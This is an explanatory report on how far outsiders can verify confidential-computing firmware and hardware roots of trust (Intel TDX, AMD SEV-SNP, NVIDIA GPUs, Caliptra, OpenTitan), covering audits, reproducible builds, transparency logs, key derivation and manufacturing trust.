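Outsiders can check only part of the firmware, because no vendor has opened everything that a confidential virtual machine depends on. Intel publishes the source code of the module that isolates TDX virtual machines, along with instructions for rebuilding it. AMD has published part of the Secure Processor's firmware for one processor generation, and NVIDIA keeps its GPUs' security firmware closed.

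### What the hidden firmware can reach

Intel designed TDX so that a confidential virtual machine would not have to trust Intel's Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). Other closed firmware matters more for confidential computing, although public debate often centres on the CSME.

| Firmware | What it can reach | Inside the TCB of a confidential virtual machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's CSME | Ordinary memory, the startup process and, on some machines, the network | No, by design |
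| Intel's and AMD's microcode | How the processor carries out instructions | Yes |
| Intel's TDX module and its loaders | The virtual machines' memory and keys | Yes |
| AMD Secure Processor firmware | Memory keys, launch, migration and attestation | Yes |
| NVIDIA's GPU security firmware | Keys for traffic with the processor, protected GPU memory and attestation | Yes |

The CSME is a small computer in the chipset, with its own processor and about 1.5 MB of memory. *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine*, a 2019 Black Hat presentation, says it helps start the machine, loads microcode, runs security services and provides remote management. Positive Technologies says it has unrestricted access to memory containing user data. But Intel says TDX lets customers exclude the cloud platform's firmware from the TCB. If the design works, the CSME should get nothing useful from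 reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, although it could still shut down the server or attack ordinary software on it.

Customers who use TDX can't avoid trusting Intel's microcode. Part of it, called MCHECK, confirms that the server's processors and memory ranges are set up correctly for TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review by Google staff, calls this check "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

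AMD's Secure Processor is also unavoidable, because SEV-SNP cannot work without it. Asad and colleagues describe it as an Arm core that starts before the main processor cores and carries out every command to launch or migrate a virtual machine. Malicious Secure Processor firmware would control SEV-SNP's protections, so unlike malicious CSME firmware under TDX, it would not have to get past them.

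NVIDIA's H100 GPU divides the work among several small processors. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust. Another processor sets up encryption keys with the driver in the virtual machine. A third, SEC2, appears to hold the GPU's identity key and sign its reports.

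Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this by intercepting the driver's messages and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The evidence conflicted, because the patents assign jobs to SEC2 that an NVIDIA talk had assigned to the FSP. The researchers also tried to read the H100's control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations still returned data, and without documentation the team could not tell whether that was dangerous.

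### Does network isolation contain a management-engine backdoor?

Techzine reports that two researchers disagree about the CSME. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures who formerly directed Britain's Digital Security by Design programme, argues that a firewall cannot contain it. The engine has its own network software but shares the host's network addresses, so a firewall cannot distinguish its traffic from the host's. An encrypted connection to an attacker would look like ordinary web traffic.

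Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French institute EURECOM, has demonstrated firmware backdoors himself. He replies that a backdoor doesn't help an attacker who can't first get into the cloud provider's network. Providers with France's SecNumCloud certification must isolate their management systems and divide up their networks, so he thinks only attackers with great resources and expertise could use such a backdoor. Goodacre thinks states would be able to. Both accept that the weakness exists and that AMD has the same problem.

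Francillon's argument is stronger than Goodacre's for a data centre that lets servers contact only approved addresses. A firewall can block traffic to unapproved destinations without identifying which processor sent it, although a capable attacker might hide data in permitted connections. Goodacre's argument is stronger for office computers, which usually need the open internet. His risk analysis is about Intel vPro, a platform for business PCs.

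Both arguments concern an attacker who starts outside the network, but confidential computing is also supposed to protect customers from the operator, who is already inside it. An operator with malicious AMD firmware could read a virtual machine's memory without sending anything through a firewall. Techzine calls AMD's coprocessor the equivalent of Intel's management engine. That comparison is reasonable for remote backdoors but misleading for confidential computing, because only AMD's coprocessor is in the trusted computing base (TCB).

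### From documentation to published audits

A backdoor that a vendor puts in its official firmware passes attestation, because the measurement matches the official release. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore argues that attestation should be combined with outside review, so that customers can find out who reviewed the code and confirm that the server is running the reviewed version. The framework proposes signed statements from reviewers and three levels of openness, depending on whether the reviewers are the vendor's own staff, outsiders with private access, or anyone who wants to look.

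Documentation is the least a vendor can provide. It describes how the firmware should behave, which helps researchers spot faults, but it doesn't prove that the firmware matches the description. In a private audit, the vendor shows the code to a chosen reviewer and keeps the findings confidential. This can get flaws fixed, but customers have to trust the vendor and the reviewer about what happened. A published audit lets customers see what the reviewer examined and found, though they still need evidence that the vendor shipped the same code. For example, AWS published an audit of its Nitro system, but according to the framework, nothing technical ties the audited designs to the ones AWS uses.

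The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, launched a standard audit scheme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. An approved laboratory models the likely threats, reviews the product and gives the vendor a confidential report. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the laboratory also digitally signs a short version for publication. IOActive recommends that the review of a security processor include the RTL, the human-readable design from which a chip's circuits are generated.

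NCC Group, another security company, explains that S.A.F.E. reviews don't give a pass or fail. The short report shows that a laboratory followed a common method, and customers must decide whether any remaining flaws matter to them. The scheme originally lacked a list of what products should achieve. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the project added one in January 2026. Microsoft reported in 2023 that AMD had tried out a published short report for its MI300X GPUs, but that trial didn't cover the Secure Processor in EPYC servers.

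Intel has gone further with TDX by letting Google and Microsoft, which both sell TDX virtual machines, study the code and publish their findings. Google Project Zero (2023), Intel and Swidowski and colleagues describe the three reviews:

| Review | What it covered | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Google, published in 2023 | TDX 1.0, before its release | 10 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Most of the code, especially features new in version 1.5 | 6, of which three broke TDX's basic promise to protect data |
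| Google, 2025 | Version 1.5, especially moving running virtual machines between servers | 5, of which one let the hypervisor fully compromise a virtual machine |

Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, which helps explain why later reviewers kept finding flaws. Intel told Google that it had fixed all five 2025 vulnerabilities by the time the report appeared in February 2026. Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

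These reviews are good evidence that Intel lets capable outsiders look for mistakes and then fixes them. They are weaker evidence that TDX has no backdoor, because they left out important code. Google's team could not review MCHECK in 2025, because its source was not available, and treated the enclave that signs TDX quotes as out of scope. Google and Microsoft have a commercial interest in customers trusting TDX, although they would also be harmed if it failed.

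More flaws have appeared since. Google Cloud announced fixes for two in AMD's firmware in April 2026, and its *Security bulletins* reported in August that several new TDX vulnerabilities could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Intel (2026) argues from such disclosures that its products are safer, counting 55 vulnerabilities in AMD's confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025 and 31 in its own. But the count comes from a competitor, and the totals depend on how hard people looked and what each company disclosed.

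### Why source code is not enough

Anyone can search published source code for flaws, but a processor runs the binary file that a compiler produces from it. A vendor could publish clean source and sign a binary compiled from a version with a few extra lines. The signature would still be valid because it shows only that the vendor approved the binary.

An outsider can rule this out by compiling the published source and checking that the result is identical to the official binary, since any difference would change the hash. Ordinary compilation often fails this test even when everyone is honest, because the binary may include the time of compilation or a folder name from the developer's computer. A reproducible build removes such differences, so the same source always produces the same file. A match proves that the binary came from the published source, but reviewers still have to judge whether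 that source is safe.

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested how often they could reproduce the software that developers run inside TEEs from its source code. They did not study chipmakers' firmware. They selected 115 active projects from a public list of SGX software and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Only 27 provided both source code and an official binary or measurement to compare a build with. The researchers compiled 25 of these. Seven builds matched when the researchers used only public instructions, and three more matched after the developers supplied missing details. The researchers could not reproduce the other 105 projects, or 91 percent of the sample.

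Builds often failed to match the official versions for minor reasons. One project's build matched only after its developers revealed which folder they had used for the official build. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed to control every build input were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identified build system. The choice between SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP made no statistically significant difference to reproducibility.

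The researchers also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one treated reproducibility as a priority. Another said that making an existing project reproducible had taken a full-time employee five or six weeks. Chipmakers could easily spare an employee for that long, though firmware may be harder to reproduce than the software in this study.

### What outsiders can rebuild and run

Intel's TDX module is the most open of the firmware discussed here. Intel publishes its source, a signed binary for every release, and build instructions that should produce an identical file. It also publishes source and build instructions for the loader that starts the module. TDX quotes include a hash of the module, so a customer who rebuilds it could confirm that a rented server is running the published code.

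The Transparency Framework described the module's builds as reproducible in 2024, but CENSUS found no way to rebuild the module in April 2025. The accounts may differ because the build instructions can change between releases. Anyone can check a particular release by running the build, without having to trust a private audit.

Rebuilding the module does not let outsiders run their own version. Jaehyeon Lee, a graduate student who wanted to experiment with a modified module, asked about this on Intel's community forum and quoted a GitHub discussion, according to which Intel provides no environment for unsigned modules. Intel has a good reason to block unsigned modules on production servers, where an operator could otherwise load one that reads customers' data. But the restriction also means that independent researchers cannot easily test changes on real hardware.

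AMD has opened less. In May 2024, its published source matched version 1.55.25 of the SEV firmware for Genoa, the fourth EPYC generation. AMD has since fixed more flaws, so an up-to-date server probably runs different code. Under its licence, AMD offers the source for people "to assess", limits its use to AMD hardware and accepts no contributions.

The published source code covers only one program on the Secure Processor. A commenter in Phoronix's forum thread *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* says that build scripts and other files are missing, and that nobody can run the program unless AMD signs it. The comment is informal evidence, but the Transparency Framework also found that the release lacked basic documentation. Reviewers can look for mistakes in this code, but they would struggle to show that it is what AMD ships. Even a successful rebuild would not identify the firmware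 on a remote server, because AMD's reports give only its version numbers.

NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel driver and attestation tools, so reviewers can examine how the virtual machine's side of the connection sets up encryption. The GPU firmware at the other end remains closed, and NVIDIA distributes some of it as signed binaries with the driver. An outsider can confirm that a GPU is running the release NVIDIA expects, but cannot confirm what that release does.

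### A public log of signed releases

Even with reproducible builds, a vendor could publish a harmless release for everyone and sign a malicious one for a single target. A public log can expose this. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list from which it cannot remove entries, and customers' software won't communicate with a server whose firmware is missing from the list. The vendor then has to log the malicious release publicly, or the target's software will reject the server running it. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

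Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple records each production release in a public log and publishes the software images for inspection. A user's device sends a request only to servers that attest to running a logged release. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, Apple has also released source code for some security components and an environment in which researchers can boot and inspect the software. Much of the system is available only as binaries, so it is easier for reviewers to see that a release exists than to establish what it does.

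Apple's log depends on the servers reporting their software accurately, so a forged attestation would defeat it. Apple designs the chips, signs the software and operates the service, so users have no second company to rely on. Apple tries to detect tampering by taking high-resolution images during manufacturing and having a third party oversee hardware audits in its data centres. The Transparency Framework describes such methods as useful but less certain than a reproducible build, because there is no scalable way to show that a finished chip matches its design.

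Intel's list of releases on GitHub is not an equivalent log, since Intel can edit it and verifiers don't have to consult it. Intel could create a proper log for the TDX module without changing its quotes, which already contain the necessary hash. AMD would first have to add such a hash to its reports.

### Why vendors keep firmware closed

The Transparency Framework says that openness requires companies to pay for documentation and reviews without a clear return, which may especially discourage smaller ones. Its survey of more than 800 non-experts found that people were more comfortable sharing data with more transparent systems. That suggests openness has some commercial benefit, but chipmakers sell mainly to server makers and cloud companies, whose priorities may differ. People's comfort can also rise without a system becoming any safer.

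Vendors also want to protect their designs from competitors. AMD's licence forbids people from using the SEV source to develop inventions they intend to patent, or to help analyse patents they already hold. With such terms, a company can publish code for inspection without giving up its rights to it, but competitors can still learn how the code works. The vendors' concern is therefore reasonable for valuable designs, but less convincing for routine code that checks signatures.

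The security argument for keeping source code secret is that publishing it helps attackers find flaws. A developer interviewed by Wilde and colleagues warned that if source is released soon after an urgent fix, attackers can learn from it what was wrong before everyone has installed the fix. A vendor could delay releasing the source until most operators have updated, but outsiders could not verify the new version until then.

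The argument is weaker as a reason for permanent secrecy, because skilled attackers can analyse binaries without the source. Google's researchers found AMD's faulty microcode check even though the microcode is closed, but by then the flaw was in five generations of server processors. Secrecy probably deters reviewers with little time or money more than it deters an intelligence agency.

AMD and NVIDIA could avoid these objections by publishing a log of hashes, one for every firmware release they sign. The hashes wouldn't reveal any source code, help competitors or show attackers what a fix had changed.

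## How does Caliptra work, and who controls its keys?

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data centre hardware such as processors, GPUs and storage drives. Anyone can read its circuit design, written in RTL, and the firmware that runs on it. The companies that use Caliptra still make their own chips, certify the identity keys inside them and sign the firmware. Customers can therefore inspect part of the root of trust, but they depend on each chipmaker's keys.

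AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly defined Caliptra, which the Open Compute Project announced at its summit in October 2022. Intel was not a founder. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an article in an industry newsletter, Microsoft and Google had wanted different roots of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips, and AMD tried to get them to agree on one design. Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, presented Caliptra as a way to make the hardware behind confidential computing more transparent. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, hosts the code.

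The founders limited Caliptra's role. It gives a chip a cryptographic identity, records which firmware the chip starts, and signs reports about it. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete design at about 1.64 million logic gates, most of them for cryptography and key storage.

### From power-on to a signed report

Caliptra follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard in which each stage of startup measures the next one and derives a new secret from the result. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, describes the sequence:

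1. The hardware reads an encrypted device secret, unique to the chip, from the fuses and decrypts it with a key built into the circuits.
2. The ROM, which is startup code that nobody can change after manufacture, derives the chip's permanent identity key from this secret. The hardware erases the decrypted secret.
3. The ROM mixes in field entropy, which is extra secret data that the chip's owner can write into separate fuses, and derives a local identity key.
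4. The ROM checks the signatures of the chip vendor and the owner on the firmware. It also compares the firmware's security version with a minimum stored in the fuses.
5. The ROM measures the first stage of the firmware, derives a key for it and starts it.
6. The first stage does the same for the runtime firmware, which handles requests for signed reports.

In simplified form, the derivation is:

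identity secret = KDF (device secret)

local secret = KDF (identity secret, field entropy)

first-stage secret = KDF (local secret, hash of the first stage, security state, hash of the owner's key)

runtime secret = KDF (first-stage secret, hash of the runtime firmware)

Each secret produces its own key pair. Changing one byte of the runtime firmware changes its hash, and therefore the runtime secret and its key pair. The altered firmware cannot calculate the original key, because the first stage does not pass on its own secret. The security state includes whether debugging is on, so unlocking a chip for debugging also changes its keys.

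The certificates follow the same order. At the factory, the vendor signs a certificate for the permanent identity key. That key signs a certificate for the local key, which signs one for the first stage, and so on. The certificates for the firmware's keys contain the firmware's hashes. Altered firmware with valid signatures would still get a certificate, but a verifier could see that its hash did not match the published release. The certificates identify the exact file for Caliptra's own firmware, whereas AMD's VCEK reflects only version numbers.

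Caliptra can also update its firmware without a restart, so a server could run a bad version for a while and then return to a good one. To expose this, Caliptra keeps a running hash of every runtime version it has started since power-on, and no version can erase an earlier entry. A verifier can compare this hash with a log of updates to see whether a bad version ran. An AI company that checked the server only once, before releasing its key, would have to request another report to detect a bad version that ran later.

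### What the owner can control

The owner is the company that runs the chip, typically a cloud provider. An AI company renting a server is not the owner and does not get these powers.

| | What the owner can do | What the chip vendor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Device secret | Add field entropy | How the factory creates the secret and whether anyone keeps a copy |
| Identity certificate | Issue its own certificate for the chip's key | The original certificate, on which outsiders normally rely |
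| Caliptra firmware | Approve or reject a release | Signing every release |
| Circuits and ROM | Read the common design | Building them into the chip |
| Rest of the chip | Check measurements of its firmware | Its design and firmware |

The fuses contain a hash of the vendor's public keys, and the ROM rejects firmware that lacks a matching signature. On chips that support it, the fuses can also hold a hash of the owner's keys. A chip with both hashes starts only firmware that both the vendor and the owner have signed, so a vendor acting under a secret order could not install a malicious Caliptra release without the owner's approval. If the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file at each cold start. Anyone could then sign as the owner, although a verifier could find the unfamiliar key's hash in the certificate.

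The owner can veto the vendor's firmware but cannot run its own. A presentation at Hot Chips (2023), an industry conference, describes the policy as "Vendor authored firmware only". An owner that found a flaw would still need the vendor to sign the fix. For an AI company, the two signatures belong to the chipmaker and the operator, so requiring the operator's signature adds no protection if a government can compel both to sign.

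Field entropy protects against someone who copied the device secret before the chip reached its owner. That person can calculate the permanent identity key, but not the local key once the owner has written new field entropy into the fuses. The owner records the local key when installing the chip and afterwards accepts only reports that trace back to it. This first registration needs separate protection, because a thief with the identity key could certify a false local key. The fuses have room for only two 16-byte values, which nobody can overwrite, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

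This defence works only for people who know the registered key. Someone with a copy of the device secret can invent field entropy, derive a local key from it, and certify that key with the genuine identity key. An AI company that only follows the certificates up to the vendor's root would accept the forged key. To detect the fraud, the company would need the operator's list of registered keys, and the operator may be the party it distrusts.

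A newer proposal would let operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. The device would generate a new key and prove that the key belonged to the same attested hardware, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for that October's Open Compute Project summit. A customer could then rely on its own certificate in later checks. Enrolment would still depend on the device's existing identity, which the vendor normally certifies. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to adopt the specification.

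### What stays with the chip vendor

Caliptra 2.1 lets the vendor generate the device secret with the chip's own random number generator, import it from outside, or combine the two methods. If the vendor imports the whole secret, equipment outside the chip handles it at least briefly. The required fields of the identity certificate do not record which method the vendor used, so a relying party cannot tell from them whether a copy of the secret might exist.

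Encrypting the secret in the fuses offers limited protection, because a whole class of chips shares the decryption key. A thief with that key would still need the contents of an individual chip's fuses, as with the shared Intel keys that Positive Technologies says it extracted. The CHIPS Alliance specification warns that keys built into the circuit design should be treated as having low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can take a chip apart to read them. Caliptra is designed to resist power glitches of the kind that exposed AMD's chip secrets, but its threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

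Caliptra does not isolate virtual machines or encrypt their memory. A processor that contains it still needs microcode and security firmware for those tasks, and the vendor can keep both closed. In Caliptra's passive mode, the chip's own startup code measures this firmware and sends Caliptra the results. If that code sent a false measurement, Caliptra would sign a report containing it. The specification lists manipulated measurements as a threat, but the entry gives no countermeasure.

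Since version 2.0, a vendor can instead use a larger subsystem, in which Caliptra itself checks the chip's other firmware before that firmware runs. This leaves less for the vendor's startup code to misreport. The subsystem includes a controller for the vendor's own firmware and reuses some components of OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the vendor also supplies the drivers if its chip can extend a TEE to attached devices.

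Publishing the design does not prevent a vendor from certifying a fake chip. The vendor could invent an identity key and use it, along with the expected firmware hashes from the public releases, to calculate all the later keys and certificates in software.

### Versions and post-quantum signatures

The dates for versions 1.0 to 2.0 come from the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra*. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 that October.

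| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2022 | First specifications and initial code |
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation and owner signatures |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes and faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Post-quantum signatures and the larger subsystem |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange and key management for encrypted drives |
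| 2.2 | Described in August 2026 | Loading firmware over USB |

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures used in today's certificates. An attacker could then forge a vendor's certificate without stealing its key. The danger is greater for identities that last as long as the chip, and Caliptra's permanent identity certificate expires in 9999. Version 2 therefore adds a second signature to each certificate, using ML-DSA, a method designed to resist quantum computers. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, which is designed to protect the exchange of encryption keys from the same threat.

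### Which products contain it?

The best evidence of finished hardware with Caliptra concerns the AST2700, ASPEED's chip for managing servers remotely. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, saw one on a circuit board and reported that the chip adds Caliptra. Startup code in a public repository of QEMU, a hardware emulator, also handles Caliptra firmware files for two revisions of the chip. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, says its products offer Caliptra 1.0 as an option.

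ScaleFlux has announced a solid-state drive controller that complies with Caliptra 2.0. According to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026), the company planned to start sending samples to customers in the last quarter of 2026, so the announcement is not evidence that the controller is on general sale yet.

Bryankel reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra, and *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) says it is in production in data centre chips, but these broader claims are harder to check because neither source names a product. In 2022 SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024 and to require it from suppliers, and AMD to follow soon after. None of these sources identifies an AMD server processor or an NVIDIA GPU that ships with Caliptra. Such chips may exist, but an AI company cannot assume that a server has Caliptra just because its chipmaker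 helped found the project.

### Four founders and a three-quarters vote

The four founding companies make up Caliptra's technical committee, which decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, three can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. The committee also decides how the project is run and who may use the Caliptra trademark.

Outsiders can attend meetings and submit code. Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process* says that large changes, including those that affect security, need the committee's approval. The consortium also reviews the code and must approve anything critical to security. A company that disagreed with a decision could modify its own copy under the open-source licence, but the committee could refuse to let it use the Caliptra name.

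This arrangement makes it harder for one vendor, or a government pressuring it, to hide a weakness in the common source code, because competitors review the changes and the public can read them. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers an outside assessment, commissioned by Microsoft, of version 0.9. Bryankel says that independent firms also carry out formal verification, which checks properties of the circuits mathematically.

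But the committee governs only Caliptra's design, and each vendor issues the identity certificates for its own chips. All four committee members are American companies. A foreign customer worried about the US government can read the public source code, but no independent party could refuse to certify a false key.

### One design in many chips

If several vendors use the same circuits and firmware, one mistake can affect all their products. MacDonald and colleagues, whose team included a Caliptra developer and former Google employees, built a system of AI agents to look for such mistakes. To test it, they first reviewed 295 changes to Caliptra's main firmware after a March 2026 release and found 34 security-relevant bugs that developers had fixed from April onwards. Five of these bugs had public CVE numbers. One of the five let code elsewhere on the chip send privileged commands without a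 proper check, which could disable Caliptra or give that code direct access to memory.

The count of 34 known bugs overstates the immediate danger because the researchers included missing extra safeguards and flaws in unfinished features, and did not require a working attack on a real chip. Maintainers also confirmed 37 of the system's reports on Caliptra's runtime firmware as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, though some reports from different runs may describe the same bug.

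Vendors can fix mutable firmware with an update, and verifiers can then reject the old version's hash. Flaws in the ROM or the circuits remain in every chip already made. Caliptra's openness also helps attackers search for flaws. An AI scan of the runtime firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model, and the researchers have published their tool. Developers can use it too, and three open root-of-trust projects now check proposed changes with it before accepting them.

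A shared design with many reviewers could be safer than separate designs from each vendor. An AI company needs both the processor and the GPU to be secure, so two designs give an attacker two chances to find a fatal flaw. A shared design is a greater problem for any scheme meant to survive the failure of one vendor, because the same Caliptra flaw could defeat both vendors' chips at once.

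## What does OpenTitan open, and can anyone check the finished chip?

OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. Companies can build it as a separate chip, with its own processor and memory, or put it inside a larger one. The project publishes the designs for the digital circuits and the tests for them, but the random number generator, the memories that store secrets and the factory's own files are closed. Customers have no practical way to confirm that every transistor in a working chip matches the published design.

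Google launched OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, which now manages it. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* describes two main designs. Earl Grey is a separate chip, and Darjeeling, like Caliptra, is a block built into larger chips.

### A server's startup, not its AI workload

Google has long put small security chips called Titan in its servers and network equipment. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, the chips identify each machine and measure the software it starts with. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan among the open-source projects behind these chips.

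An OpenTitan chip can show that a server started with the expected software, but it can't replace SEV-SNP or TDX because it does not isolate a customer's virtual machine or encrypt its memory. Google itself needs both kinds of technology. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google's first AI accelerator for confidential inference, the TPU 8tx, uses AMD EPYC processors as its hosts. An AI company renting a TPU 8tx would still depend on AMD's keys.

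### Who signs what at startup

OpenTitan's documents distinguish the silicon creator, which makes the chip and gives it its first identity, from the owner, which decides what software it runs. Each stage of startup checks the signature on the next:

| Stage | Who signs it |
|---|---|
| ROM, fixed in the circuits | Nobody, because it cannot change |
| ROM extension, stored in flash memory | The creator |
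| Bootloader | The owner |
| Kernel, the core of the operating software | The owner |

The chip also derives its keys from these stages. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the calculation, here in simplified form:

creator root key = KDF (secret in the fuses, secret in flash, chip state and ROM hash, device identifier, value for the ROM extension, secret built into the circuits)

owner key = KDF (creator root key, owner secret, value for the owner's software)

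The value for the ROM extension can be a hash of the code or a tag that the creator chooses. A tag lets the chip keep its identity after a security fix. But a malicious version with the same tag would also keep the identity, along with a certificate that the creator issued for the good version.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two certificates. The creator signs the first, which certifies that the hardware is genuine and records the hashes of the ROM and its extension. The chip signs the second with its creator-certified key to certify the current owner's identity key and bootloader. The owner can also certify that identity key through its own certificate authority, so the owner's systems no longer have to consult the creator's authority.

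### Changing the owner

Caliptra's owner can reject the vendor's firmware but cannot run its own. OpenTitan's owner can. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* explains how a chip passes from one company to another:

1. The current owner erases its secrets and signs a command that unlocks the chip.
2. The new owner generates keys for signing software, unlocking the chip and approving the next owner. It gives the public halves to the current owner.
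3. The current owner signs these public keys. The creator can do this instead.
4. When the chip restarts, the ROM extension checks the signature, generates a new random owner secret and stores the new keys.
5. Once the new owner's software has started successfully, the chip disables the old keys.

The creator cannot unlock a chip that someone else owns, so it cannot use this procedure to take the chip back. Google values the arrangement because an owner can update its software without waiting for another company's signature. But the creator still signs the ROM extension, which runs before the owner's code and generates the owner secret. A manufacturer can also disable ownership transfer for a particular product.

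The new owner secret gives some protection against a creator that kept copies of the factory secrets, because the creator can't calculate the owner's identity key from those copies alone. The creator could still make a fake owner key and certify it with the chip's original identity. As with Caliptra's field entropy, only someone with a record of the real key would notice.

### From Google's laboratory to Chromebooks

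Google began using dedicated security chips from other companies in 2009. By 2014 it had decided to design its own because suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). OpenTitan's developers sent the Earl Grey design for manufacture in November 2023, and the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began producing the commercial version in February 2025. In March 2026 Google announced that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks.

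The move into data centres has taken longer than Google expected. In February 2025 Google said it expected the chip in Chromebooks later that year and in data centres shortly afterwards. Its *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) then gave the data-centre date as later in 2026. The public evidence on whether this has happened is contradictory. By March 2026 lowRISC's home page described the chip as in production for Google's data centres, while Google was still preparing to deploy it there. But lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), a July announcement of the next version, mentions only Chromebooks as a product with the current chip. In late November lowRISC's *Newsroom* listed no announcement of a completed data-centre deployment. Google may have begun deployment, but it has not publicly confirmed this.

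Rivos, a chip company, announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, and lowRISC says Rivos uses the design in its production server chips. None of these chips is for sale on the open market. In principle, any company can manufacture OpenTitan under its free licence, and Realtek, another Taiwanese chipmaker, plans to develop its own separate chips, according to lowRISC's *Realtek Joins OpenTitan Coalition to Develop Discrete Hardware Root of Trust Devices*. A second manufacturer would let buyers choose whom to trust with production.

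### What the tests cover

The published design has had a lot of scrutiny. OpenTitan had 176 contributors in February 2025 and more than 275 in March 2026, and now has more than 300 according to its website. Developers run over 40,000 tests in a night. Google reports that the tests exercise more than 90 percent of the design's code and of the behaviours its developers planned to check. These tests simulate the design on ordinary computers, so they find mistakes in the code but do not check a chip that a factory has made from it.

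The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested early engineering samples and production versions of the chip. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* assumes a skilled attacker who has the chip in hand. The researchers etched and milled the packages to expose the silicon. They then tried to learn keys by measuring side effects of the chip's calculations, and to make the chip skip checks by disturbing it with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. They also recorded the faint light that working transistors give off, which helped them find the security-critical parts. The tests covered the main processor, the memory and the circuits that perform cryptography.

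Fraunhofer AISEC says the work led to "several hardening measures" for future versions of the silicon, but it does not list the weaknesses behind them or say how serious they were. If the measures need new circuits, the chips already in Chromebooks will never get them. Outsiders can at least repeat much of the work, because the project publishes its tools for these attacks, which few makers of security chips do. The institute worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton on the evaluation and has since joined the project as its testing partner, so although it is an outside laboratory, it is no longer independent of the project.

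The evaluation measured how well the chip resists attack. The laboratory does not report having checked whether the chip is a faithful copy of the published design.

### Six things to take on trust

Bellemare's research agenda for TEEs that are secure against both physical attackers and their own makers helps to locate this problem. Bellemare lists six assumptions that users of current TEEs such as Intel SGX have to make. Most also apply to a root of trust:

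| Assumption | What users have to believe | What OpenTitan changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure design | The design is as secure as the maker claims | Anyone can review the digital part |
| 2. Faithful manufacture | The factory built that design | Very little |
| 3. Secret creation of the root key | Nobody learned the key during manufacture | The chip can generate its own secrets, but the maker can choose to supply them |
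| 4. Protection of the root key afterwards | Someone with the chip cannot extract the key cheaply | Outsiders can test the countermeasures |
| 5. Secure computation | Work inside the TEE does not leak, for instance through power use | It protects its own cryptography, not an AI model running elsewhere |
| 6. Unforgeable attestation | Nobody can fake a report | The creator can still certify a false chip |

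Source code helps most with checking the design. Manufacturing the chip faithfully matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a dishonest factory could undermine the other protections too.

### From published code to a finished chip

Software converts the RTL into a network of logic gates, a step called synthesis, and arranges the gates into a layout. The factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils it uses to print each layer onto a silicon wafer. It then cuts the wafer into chips, which a packaging company mounts and tests.

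| Step | What outsiders cannot see | What a malicious party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the design | The maker's private constants and secrets | Share the secrets, or hide other edits among the changes |
| Adding the closed parts | The random number generator, attack sensors, memories and fuses | Make "random" numbers predictable, or leave a way to read the fuses |
| Synthesis and layout | The workings of commercial tools and the foundry's library of gates | Add a small circuit or weaken a countermeasure |
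| Making the masks | Files and masks in transit | Swap or alter individual gates |
| Fabrication | What happens to each wafer | Change how some transistors behave without moving a wire |
| Testing and packaging | What happens to each chip | Substitute altered chips, or misuse the codes that unlock test functions |
| Provisioning | The equipment that handles the keys | Copy secrets or certify a chip that does not exist |

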